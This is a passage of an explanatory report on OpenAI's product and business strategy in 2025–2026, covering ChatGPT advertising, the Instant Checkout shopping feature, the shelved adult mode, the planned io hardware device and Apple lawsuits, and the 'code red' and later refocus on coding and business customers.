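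The argument is reasonable, but it justifies only a limited amount of advertising. If serving a free user costs about $9 a year, ads that bring in $36 a year from that user would cover the cost four times over. The rest would go towards OpenAI's other costs or its profits. In the January announcement, OpenAI said it pursued advertising "always in support of" its mission, wording that lets it spend the money on almost anything.

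Critics worry about what OpenAI will do when it depends on advertisers. People ask ChatGPT for advice partly because it isn't trying to sell them anything. Axios described ads as a threat to that appeal, and mentioned the common criticism that advertising encourages technology companies to keep people on their services for as long as possible. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. But it can show more ads to people who stay longer, so keeping the promise will mean giving up more revenue as advertising grows.

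OpenAI wrote in March that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that few users dismissed the ads. In August it reported that the measures "remained strong". It did not publish the measures, and in March most users were seeing few or no ads. People also cannot easily tell whether an advertiser has influenced an answer, so they might keep trusting ChatGPT even if one had.

Landymore reported that many users were furious about the ads, but ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users between February and September. This growth gives some support to OpenAI's side, since the ads have not driven people away in large numbers. However, ChatGPT might have gained more users without ads, and many countries only got them in August.

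It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep ads separate from answers. It still labels ads and promises that they do not affect answers, but some of its plans would make ads more like the rest of the conversation. In January it described ads that would let users ask questions before buying, and in August it said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to deal with users. It has also given advertisers more ways to target users. In February it promised protections against narrow targeting, and by August it was offering "custom audiences", a term that in online advertising usually means lists of particular people, such as a shop's past customers.

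Outsiders could test whether ads affect answers by asking ChatGPT the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and comparing how often it recommends advertisers' products. They would have to repeat this many times, because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary even without ads.

### Buying things inside ChatGPT

OpenAI first tried to earn money from shopping by charging a commission. It launched Instant Checkout in the United States on September 29, 2025, for both free users and subscribers. When someone asked for running shoes under $100, for example, ChatGPT showed products from around the web. Some had a "Buy" button that let the user confirm the address and payment details and complete the order without leaving the conversation.

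ChatGPT passed the order to the shop, which took the payment, sent the goods and handled returns. They communicated through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a technical standard that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. The shop paid OpenAI a small fee for each completed purchase. OpenAI did not disclose the amount, and it refunded the fee if the customer returned the product, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*.

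In *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI said it would not favour products with a buy button. But it also said that when several shops sold the same product, it would rank them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. A shop without Instant Checkout could therefore appear lower in the list, which gave it a reason to adopt the feature and pay the fee.

Few shops joined Instant Checkout. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, was available from the start, and OpenAI said more than a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, would follow soon. Five months later, Shopify's president said only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

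Shoppers were not very interested in buying inside ChatGPT either. Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen many sales, although ChatGPT sent useful traffic to its site (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026). Walmart's Daniel Danker said that people were a third as likely to buy a product inside ChatGPT as when they had to click through to Walmart's site. The products on offer were different, which may explain some of the gap.

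Danker thought the main problem was that Instant Checkout handled one item at a time. People who already had items in their Walmart basket did not want to pay separately for another, and they worried about getting five boxes instead of one. OpenAI had planned to add baskets with several items. Retailers also wanted coupons, loyalty points, real-time stock levels and store pickup.

Even with those features, some retailers would have been reluctant to give up their own checkout, which lets them suggest other products and learn about their customers. Marshal Cohen of the research firm Circana told Modern Retail that a retailer without control of checkout risked becoming a mere supplier of goods.

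Shoppers may also not have been ready to buy through AI tools. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* reported the results of a March 2026 survey of people in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly used AI tools to answer questions. Completing a purchase was the least common use, while researching products was among the two most common. These results do not show that people would refuse a better checkout, because few had been able to try one.

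On March 24, 2026, the day it announced the end of Sora, OpenAI said merchants could now use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. It wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. Users got pictures, side-by-side comparisons and more current prices. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and other large retailers supplied their product lists.

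Retailers can also build apps that run inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app lets customers log in to their accounts, use loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. Most other retailers with apps send people to their own sites to pay, according to Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce*.

OpenAI's announcement did not mention a fee on purchases that people complete in a shop's own checkout. Without one, OpenAI would earn money from shopping mainly through ads. Ads suit the way people use ChatGPT because OpenAI can charge for a click even if the customer pays elsewhere or buys nothing. Many of the same retailers are potential advertisers, and OpenAI's ad system can also use their product lists.

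### The adult-content plan

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, saying OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned the feature for December, then delayed it to the first quarter of 2026. In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026).

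Altman did not present the feature as a way to make money, but it might have attracted subscribers. It would probably have added little advertising revenue, since OpenAI already kept ads away from much less sensitive subjects.

OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Advisers feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. At a meeting in January, one warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode plans indefinitely* (2026), which cites an earlier Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

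Keeping children out was another problem. OpenAI wanted to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of asking everyone for identification. In tests, the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder put the number of under-age users at 100 million a week, so at that rate about 12 million could have got through. Stricter identity checks would have reduced that number, but many adults might have refused to hand over their documents.

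OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers trained them on material that included it, the models sometimes produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees asked whether the project had anything to do with OpenAI's mission.

The Next Web thought the investors' objection may have been decisive. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" in adult mode and did not want OpenAI to risk its reputation for it. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* noted that these sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how much the investors' view mattered. The age-checking problem would have been a good reason to delay the feature even if investors had liked it.

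OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. It did not rule the feature out but gave no new release date.

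## What became of OpenAI's plan for a consumer device?

OpenAI kept its hardware project going while it closed Sora and shelved adult mode. It bought io, a hardware startup, in 2025 and planned to sell its first device in the second half of 2026. It later told a court that the device would not ship before the end of February 2027. At the end of November 2026, the public had still not seen it, and OpenAI and Apple were suing each other over trade secrets.

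### The purchase of io

Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, founded io in 2024 with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. By then, Ive's separate design firm, LoveFrom, had been working with OpenAI for a year. On May 21, 2025, Altman and Ive announced in *A letter from Sam & Jony* (2025) that io would merge with OpenAI. The merger closed on July 9. Ive did not become an employee, and LoveFrom stayed independent while taking on design work across OpenAI.

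The deal valued io at about $6.5 billion. OpenAI already owned 23% and paid $5 billion in its own shares for the other 77%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires Jony Ive’s io Products in $6.5B all-stock deal* (2025). Some outlets put the valuation at $6.4 billion, but they agree that OpenAI paid $5 billion.

Io was OpenAI's largest acquisition up to then and brought in about 55 engineers, developers and manufacturing specialists, as Waters reported in *OpenAI to Acquire Io, Plans Consumer AI Hardware Push* (2025). The price works out at almost $120 million a person. Since io had nothing on sale, OpenAI was paying for the team and its designs.

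The two founders promised little in public. Their letter described products that "inspire, empower and enable" people, but did not specify a product, price or date.

### Why would a software company want its own device?

ChatGPT already runs on phones and computers, but Apple and Google control the software on almost all phones, and Google also makes a competitor, Gemini. Apple added ChatGPT to the iPhone under a partnership announced in 2024. In January 2026, Apple made a deal with Google to run Siri and other features on Gemini, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). OpenAI could do little about that, because Apple chooses the iPhone's built-in assistant.

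Apple can also change the rules for other companies' software. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that an update to Apple's Mac software would add steps to the process of approving outside agents, and that a job advertisement suggested Apple was building its own agent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Supplier Access, Employee and Trade-Secret Claims Against Apple* (2026) summarized that report.

Tony Fadell, who helped create the iPod and the iPhone, thinks OpenAI wants its own device mainly to collect data about people's surroundings. He told Edwards, in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (2026), that Apple's privacy rules keep this data from OpenAI, so OpenAI has to build its own microphones, cameras and other sensors. A device on the kitchen counter could detect that a pan was about to boil over, for example, whereas ChatGPT on a phone would need the user to point the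 camera at it.

Fadell has no stated role in the project and somewhat overstates the limits. iPhone users can let ChatGPT use the microphone, the camera and their location, but an app cannot keep the camera running in the background or read what is in other apps. These limits also protect users. OpenAI sells advertising and wants to put a camera in people's living rooms, so it will have to persuade them that it will not misuse what the camera records.

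Hardware could also help OpenAI keep its customers. In *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (2026), Herrera argued that a device would give people a reason to use OpenAI's models even when rivals' were just as good. That matters more now that OpenAI no longer clearly leads.

Income from sales is a weaker reason, at least at first. Suppose OpenAI sells a device for $300 and keeps $90 after paying for manufacturing and distribution. A million sales would bring in $300 million, about 3% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI would have to sell about 56 million devices to earn back the $5 billion in shares. Altman hopes for sales on that scale. According to Fortune (2026), he imagines AI devices replacing smartphones as the main consumer gadget.

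### The name and the timetable

Within weeks of OpenAI announcing the name "io", a judge temporarily barred the company from using it for related products. iyO, a startup with a voice-controlled headset that it calls an "audio computer", had sued for trademark infringement in June 2025. It claimed that Altman, Ive and OpenAI had known about its technology since at least 2022 and had discussed investing as late as spring 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. It also said investors had lost interest because of confusion over the names.

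OpenAI appealed, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the order on December 3, 2025, in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025). OpenAI had not sold anything, but the judges wrote that trademark infringement "does not require any actual sale", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Trademark Injunction Against OpenAI Company* (2025). According to iyO's press release, which 9to5Mac summarised, the court also recognised a danger of "reverse confusion", in which a large newcomer makes a name so familiar that customers take the smaller, older company for the imitator.

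OpenAI gave up the name "Io" in a court filing on February 9, 2026. It asked the judge to leave the temporary order in place and move the next hearing from April 2026 to January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026).

OpenAI had said it was on track to launch in the second half of 2026, but in the same filing it said the first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027, 9to5Mac reported. It had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027*.

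The trademark case probably did not cause the delay, because the order covered the name and left OpenAI free to develop the device. OpenAI had a reason to give the judge a late date, since a distant launch made it easier to argue that the hearing could wait, but later reports also pointed to 2027. The February date is the earliest possible one, and OpenAI has not announced when it will start selling the device.

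### What is the device?

Most of the known details come from unnamed sources. In February 2026 The Information reported that the first product would be a smart speaker with a camera, designed to learn about its users and their surroundings. OpenAI was also developing a lamp and considering glasses, according to a summary in MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

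In July, Bloomberg reported that the speaker would have a battery and parts that moved on their own, but no screen, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026). In August, Bloomberg described it as doughnut-shaped and said it would cost more than $300, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026).

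| | Stated by OpenAI | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Nothing | Doughnut-shaped speaker with a camera, a battery and moving parts, but no screen |
| Price | Nothing | More than $300 |
| Launch | Not before the end of February 2027 | Early 2027 |
| Name | Not "io" or "iyO" | Nothing |
| Later products | Nothing specific | A lamp, possibly glasses |

The speaker is the most likely first product because The Information and Bloomberg both described one, five months apart. Many other articles repeat these two outlets' reporting, so they add little evidence. Rumours of a phone, a pendant and a pen could also be true, since OpenAI is planning several devices. In July a person familiar with the plans told Herrera that the design of the first device was final.

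The team has grown to more than 400 people, about seven times the number who came from io. It works in io's old building, across San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters. Gupta, in *OpenAI files counterclaims against Apple in hardware secrets case* (2026), reported that more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI, but that figure covers the whole company.

### The dispute with Apple

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, io Products and two former Apple employees: Tang Tan, io's co-founder and now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer. Apple alleged a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Apple accused Liu of keeping a company laptop and exploiting a weakness in Apple's network to download confidential files. It also said OpenAI had tried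 to learn about Apple's manufacturing techniques and suppliers.

OpenAI replied in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it did not have or want Apple's secrets. It published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help with their work after Liu left. One employee asked about a technical detail six weeks later, and another person in the conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

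The messages give some support to OpenAI's claim that Apple was careless about former employees' access. They show colleagues copying files with Liu's cooperation and continuing to use Liu's online storage account for several days. But OpenAI chose which messages to publish, and those it published do not address the allegation that Liu downloaded files through a weakness in the network.

Apple asked the court to stop OpenAI from using the disputed information while the case continued. The judge said the court was "highly likely" to agree, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). In October OpenAI promised not to use the information and agreed to have 14 employees' devices copied and examined, as Levytam reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]* (2026). The judge also told OpenAI to hand over some documents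 faster and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

If OpenAI has none of Apple's secrets, it can keep its promise without changing the device. If some of those secrets did influence the device, OpenAI might have to change a design it had reportedly finished, which could delay the launch again.

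OpenAI countersued on November 27. It accused Apple of pressuring suppliers that both companies use and of discouraging employees from leaving for competitors. It also alleged that Apple had rehired someone who, during six months at OpenAI, saw details of an unreleased device and the plans for later ones. Apple called the countersuit a distraction, Gizchina reported in *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026). The court has not ruled on either company's allegations. The supplier claim could matter most for the device's timetable, because OpenAI has never manufactured a consumer product and depends on companies that may not want to upset Apple.

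### Why did the project survive?

OpenAI kept its hardware team when Simo told employees in March 2026 to put "side quests" aside. It had good reasons to reconsider the device too, because the device was late, was meant for consumers and had not earned any money.

The $5 billion in shares that OpenAI had handed over the previous summer should not have mattered much to the decision, because cancelling the project would not have recovered them. OpenAI only had to compare the remaining costs with the income it still expected. But giving up on its largest acquisition within a year would have embarrassed the company while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it would probably have lost many of the engineers.

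The long lead time also protected the project. Sora's downloads fell month after month, but the device has no sales figures yet because it is not on sale. If each of the 400 employees costs $500,000 a year, the team would cost $200 million a year, compared with a reported loss of about $365 million a year on Sora. Most of that $200 million pays for people, and a device in development needs few AI chips, so cancelling it would have freed few of the chips that OpenAI wanted for coding and business products.

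Altman's support must have helped the device. He announced the purchase together with Ive and appeared with him in a film about it. But his support was not enough to save a project, since OpenAI dropped both Sora and the plan for erotic conversations, which he had also supported.

The device's link to ChatGPT is a better explanation. OpenAI wants the speaker to feel like a physical version of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Moon's *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker* (2026). Sora had its own feed and needed its own audience, while the device would give existing ChatGPT users another way to reach the assistant. Apple's deal with Google, two months before the refocus, also made it riskier for OpenAI to rely on other companies' phones.

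OpenAI will need more chips to run the device's AI once people start using it. At half a cent an answer, the figure used earlier for illustration, an owner who asks 50 questions a day would cost OpenAI $7.50 a month. The $90 left over from a $300 sale would cover one year of answers, or less if the speaker also had to analyse pictures from its camera. After that, OpenAI would need a subscription, advertising or cheaper computing to avoid losing money on its heaviest users. Fadell expects OpenAI to move some of the processing onto users' own devices, which would reduce the cost.

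## How did OpenAI decide to narrow its products between December 2025 and April 2026?

OpenAI narrowed its products in two rounds. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put ChatGPT ahead of other work, because Google was catching up. In March 2026 Simo told staff to concentrate on coding and business customers, where Anthropic was ahead. The first round mainly delayed projects, while the second ended several. Most of the evidence comes from leaked memos and accounts of staff meetings, because OpenAI did not describe the new strategy on its website until March 31.

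### Why did Altman declare a "code red"?

For most of 2025 OpenAI's management thought the company could pursue many things at once. In May, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Leadership expansion with Fidji Simo* that research, computing and the product business could each be a large company, and that OpenAI was growing fast enough to do them all "simultaneously". OpenAI took much the same approach to individual products, launching Sora, Instant Checkout and Atlas within a few weeks of each other that autumn.

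In mid-November, Google released its Gemini 3 model and immediately added it to its search engine. Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on several tests, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). Altman warned staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds", as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (2025).

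Altman then declared the code red on Monday, December 1, in a memo that leaked to The Information and the Wall Street Journal. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote. The priorities were speed, reliability, better images and answers that suited each user. To free people for this work, OpenAI would delay advertising, agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a daily selection of things that may interest each user (AP, 2025).

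Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing unnamed people, reported that Altman called for a "surge" but did not say exactly which fixes should come first. The accounts are consistent if Altman named the areas to improve and left the details to the teams.

OpenAI did not publish the memo, but its executives soon discussed the code red publicly. Simo told reporters that its purpose was to "marshal resources in one particular area" and to decide what could wait. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" at an event covered by Fortune (2025). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared a code red before (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

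OpenAI had declared earlier code reds in response to Claude and to the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). OpenAI's scale of urgency ran from yellow through orange to red, and it had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality (Search Engine Land, *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*).

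The name therefore makes the measure sound more desperate than it was, though some people close to OpenAI did see a serious threat. A former researcher told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI could lose its API business if Google's models became clearly better. Google could also undercut ChatGPT subscriptions by giving Gemini away.

The usage figures were less worrying for OpenAI. Gemini had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT's lead was larger than the difference between those figures, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only one week's total.

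ChatGPT's traffic had not clearly begun to shrink by November. Its website averaged roughly 194 million visits a day in both October and November, and the monthly total fell from about 6 billion to 5.84 billion because November has one day fewer. Google's Gemini was growing quickly, with visits up 14% to 1.35 billion.

Altman apparently did not want to wait until it did. A person briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn and colleagues that Altman treats a new competitor like a pandemic, which has to be fought before it spreads.

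### How did the code red end?

OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks, in late January, with a major product update. It released a new model, GPT-5.2, on December 11 and an image generator on December 16. Simo said GPT-5.2 had been in development for months, although the extra people and attention had helped with the launch. Altman soon concluded that Gemini 3 had done less damage than feared and still expected the code red to end in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

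The code red lasted a little over three months, until early March, about five weeks longer than planned. The journalist Alex Heath, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI lifted it after releasing GPT-5.4. The Mainstream's *OpenAI ends 'code red' focus on ChatGPT*, which summarised Heath's report, overstated the length as nearly four months.

On February 6 Altman told staff in a message that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, CNBC reported. Business Today's *After code red, OpenAI sees 10% ChatGPT growth* (2026) treated this as a sign that the effort had worked.

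If the 10% monthly growth figure is for weekly users, the recovery did not last. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February and took about five months to reach a billion, which is growth of roughly 2% a month. At 10% a month, it would have taken a little over a month. Altman may have been referring to a different measure, or to an unusually good January.

OpenAI resumed some of the delayed work before the code red ended. In February it showed its first ads and launched Frontier, its platform for companies' agents. Simo said in a podcast that the code red mainly applied to the teams working on ChatGPT and on research for products, and that long-term research continued.

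Ten current and former employees gave the Financial Times a less reassuring account, saying that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT (Gülen, *"Code Red" memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since a research team can carry on with fewer chips.

### Simo's warning about "side quests"

At first OpenAI seemed likely to widen its range of products again after the code red. The Mainstream expected it to pay more attention to its other projects and to add features to Sora. But when OpenAI delayed adult mode again in early March, its spokesperson said other work was more important, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal (Engadget, *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*). These priorities were still close to Altman's from December.

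Within days, Simo gave staff a different order of priorities at a company-wide meeting in the week of March 9. The Information and the Wall Street Journal both reported on the meeting on March 16, so her remarks are better documented than most of the internal decisions, although OpenAI published no transcript.

Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*, which summarised the Journal's report, quoted Simo as saying, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." Simo said OpenAI had to "nail productivity", especially for businesses, and called Anthropic's success with two agents, Claude Code for programmers and Cowork for office work, a "wake-up call". About a week after OpenAI's official code red had ended, Simo said the company was "very much acting as if it's a code red".

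Altman and Chen were still reviewing which projects to cut and expected to tell staff in the following weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026). OpenAI never published a list of side quests, but journalists made their own. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) included Sora, Atlas, the shopping tools and ChatGPT Health. The Information reported that Altman quickly denied rumours that OpenAI would also close its hardware division.

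OpenAI had made at least one of the cuts before the meeting. About two weeks earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI was retreating from selling products directly in ChatGPT, a change OpenAI announced on March 24. Other decisions changed during the review. The Journal reported on March 16 that OpenAI planned to put video generation into ChatGPT, but OpenAI abandoned that plan eight days later.

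Former insiders told the Journal that OpenAI had trouble deciding how to divide resources among its teams, and that chips moved unpredictably between them. The Sora team ran a consumer app that was one of OpenAI's best-known products, but it belonged to the research organisation, so the managers responsible for the other products did not control it. That made it harder to compare Sora's needs with those of ChatGPT or Codex.

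In an interview published after Sora's closure, Brockman said that deciding how to divide the chips was becoming more painful (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

### Would fewer products be better ones?

Simo explained the problem more fully in a memo to employees in the week of March 16. "We realized we were spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks," Simo wrote. (A stack is the set of programs a product runs on.) This had slowed the company down and made it harder to reach the quality Simo wanted. OpenAI would therefore combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas on the desktop, with Simo in charge and Brockman helping. The Journal obtained the memo, and Simo confirmed the plan on X, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to merge Atlas browser, ChatGPT, and Codex*.

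Suppose each of the three apps has its own code for remembering what a user prefers. An engineer who finds a mistake has to fix it three times, and when one team improves its version, the other two apps don't get the improvement. Users also have to repeat to Codex the preferences they have already given ChatGPT.

Brockman gave an example of this. OpenAI had built several slightly different versions of its "harness", the software that gives a model information and lets it take actions, and was replacing them with one. This is good evidence for Simo's point about ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, but it has little to do with Sora, which OpenAI closed without merging it into anything.

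Simo defended the change in a public post, quoted by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief: "Companies go through phases of exploration and phases of refocus." When a new bet starts to work, as Codex had, a company should put more into it and avoid distractions, Simo wrote. On this view, the 2025 launches were experiments, and OpenAI was now backing the one that had succeeded. Codex's weekly users had roughly quadrupled since January, to more than two million.

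The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) was less impressed and titled a comment on the news "OpenAI re-re-refocuses". Evans agreed that the projects had been experiments, but thought that OpenAI had been looking for an advantage that would last even if other companies' models were just as good, and that concentrating on coding and business would not by itself provide one.

Evans's objection is strong because OpenAI was moving into a market where a competitor already had a successful product. Simo would presumably reply that Codex was growing, while Sora was not. That is a good reason to choose Codex over Sora, but it does not show that OpenAI could keep Codex's customers if Anthropic offered something similar.

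The exploration was also short. Sora and Instant Checkout had each had about six months, long enough to show that Sora was losing users and that few shops wanted to join Instant Checkout. Atlas was only about five months old and ran only on Macs, so most computer users had never had a chance to try it. Its low profile in March is therefore weak evidence of how popular it might have become.

OpenAI did not give up everything outside coding and business. On April 2, about three weeks after warning about side quests, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying TBPN, a talk show. Axios mentioned the warning and the purchase in the same article. A talk show uses very few AI chips, so the purchase is easier to explain if OpenAI was mainly short of computing power than if it was mainly short of management attention.

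### Who took charge of the new strategy?

On March 24, the day OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Altman told staff that he would hand over direct supervision of the safety and security teams and concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and building data centres, according to The Information. He also told them that OpenAI had finished the initial development of Spud, its next major model.

Simo's product group changed its name from Applications to "AGI Deployment". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. The renaming did not move any resources, but it fitted Simo's plan to replace a collection of separate products with one general system. The AI Daily Brief concluded that Simo was now effectively running OpenAI's commercial strategy.

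That arrangement lasted ten days, until Simo went on medical leave and Brockman stepped in. Dresser took on most of Lightcap's responsibilities as chief operating officer, and Lightcap moved to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology. An internal memo seen by Axios set out these changes. They left Brockman, who was still working on Spud and its computing systems, and Dresser, who had been at OpenAI for about three months, to carry out Simo's plan.

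### What did Dresser tell customers and staff?

OpenAI published Dresser's April 8 note, *The next phase of enterprise AI*, so it is firmer evidence of the official strategy than the leaks, though it is also a sales pitch to companies. Dresser built the note around two questions customers were asking: how to use AI throughout a business, and how to make it part of each employee's daily work. OpenAI's answer to the first was Frontier, and to the second, the superapp.

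Dresser wrote that companies were tired of buying separate AI tools that did not work together. Simo had made almost the same complaint about OpenAI's own apps three weeks earlier. One combined product could in principle solve both problems, since OpenAI would maintain less software and its customers would have fewer systems to connect.

Dresser gave an example from OpenAI's sales department, where an agent researches potential customers, scores them, emails the promising ones and updates the sales records. A chatbot could help with each step, but an employee would have to copy the results from one program to the next.

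Dresser described ChatGPT's popularity as an advantage in selling to employers, and did not present business customers as an alternative to consumers. Dresser expected enterprise revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026, and it did by August. The note does not mention Sora or the other projects OpenAI had just cut.

Dresser was blunter in a separate internal memo, which leaked a few days later. Dresser wrote that the partnership with Microsoft, an early investor, had been essential but had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". Many of those companies used Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Dresser described demand from companies since OpenAI started working with Amazon's cloud business as "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Dresser was praising a new sales channel, and the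 excerpts Axios published included no sales figures to support the claim.

In the memo, Dresser also gave a commercial reason for combining products that was not in the public note. Dresser wrote that employees should stop thinking of OpenAI as a company with "separate product lines". Dresser expected better models to lead customers to use OpenAI more, connect it more closely to their own systems and buy more of its products. This would make OpenAI "harder to replace", according to the memo as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new Spud model will make all its products*.

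An insurance company that uses OpenAI's API only to summarise claims could switch to a rival's cheaper model with a modest amount of programming. Leaving would be harder if the company's agents also ran on Frontier, with access to customer records and rules about what each agent may do, and its employees worked in the superapp all day. It would then have to rebuild the agents, check their permissions and retrain its staff.

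Customers may find an integrated system convenient and still regret how hard it is to leave. The plan also partly answers Evans, because if OpenAI cannot keep its models ahead of everyone else's, it can try to keep customers by making its products a larger part of how they work. Dresser thought the main obstacle was getting AI into use across large organisations, and OpenAI was setting up a service called "DeployCo" to help with that.

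### What did OpenAI put first each time?

The two rounds had similar language and some of the same leaders, but OpenAI was responding to different competitors.

| | December 2025 | March and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main competitor | Google, after Gemini 3 | Anthropic, after Claude Code and Cowork |
| First priority | ChatGPT's speed, reliability, images and personalisation | Coding and work tools, especially for businesses |
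| Delayed or dropped | Delayed: advertising, health and shopping agents, Pulse | Dropped: Sora and the original Instant Checkout; shelved: adult mode |
| Planned length | Eight weeks | No end date |
| Main evidence | Leaked memo, then executives' public comments | Reports of a staff meeting and leaked memos, then OpenAI's own pages |

Advertising, which Altman had put on hold in December, was running again by the spring. The projects OpenAI dropped were mostly ones the December memo had not affected. These included Sora, for which OpenAI announced an agreement with Disney ten days after the memo. Adult mode is a less certain case, because advisers, staff and investors strongly objected to it for reasons that had little to do with the new priorities.

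Business customers had mattered to OpenAI in December too. Lightcap said at the time, "I wake up every day and think about enterprise." The investment firm Menlo Ventures had estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the market for business AI and OpenAI had 27%. OpenAI disputed the estimate and noted that Menlo was an investor in Anthropic. Still, OpenAI's managers knew about the competition from Anthropic when they chose to respond to Google first.

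OpenAI made the later change partly because coding agents had begun to look useful for other office work. In *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Heath that over the next six months all knowledge work would start to change as programming had. If he was right, a company that fell behind in coding agents would also fall behind in a much larger market. OpenAI could then treat coding and business as one priority, because the same agent could serve programmers, accountants and sales staff.

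Brockman rejected the idea that OpenAI was moving from consumers to businesses. Kantrowitz asked why OpenAI would do that when it seemed to be winning with consumers, and Brockman named a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems as its two top priorities. Brockman said OpenAI did not have enough chips even for those two, so other uses would have to wait.

This account differs from Simo's in March, which put coding and business users first, because Brockman made a consumer product an equal top priority. OpenAI's actions partly support Brockman's account, since the company kept the free version of ChatGPT and continued to develop it. But Brockman also said consumers might want entertainment and creative expression from AI, and Sora had been OpenAI's biggest attempt to provide them. OpenAI still served consumers but offered them a smaller range of products.

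Brockman also gave a technical reason for dropping Sora. Its video models worked differently from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and Codex, so improving both required two lines of research. OpenAI kept image generation, which was popular and used the GPT technology. This explanation fits Sora but not Instant Checkout or adult mode, which both ran on ChatGPT's own models.

Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting so heavily on the GPT models. Brockman replied, "Absolutely, yes," but argued that a company in this field had to choose.

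## What is the superapp, and why did it replace the Atlas browser?

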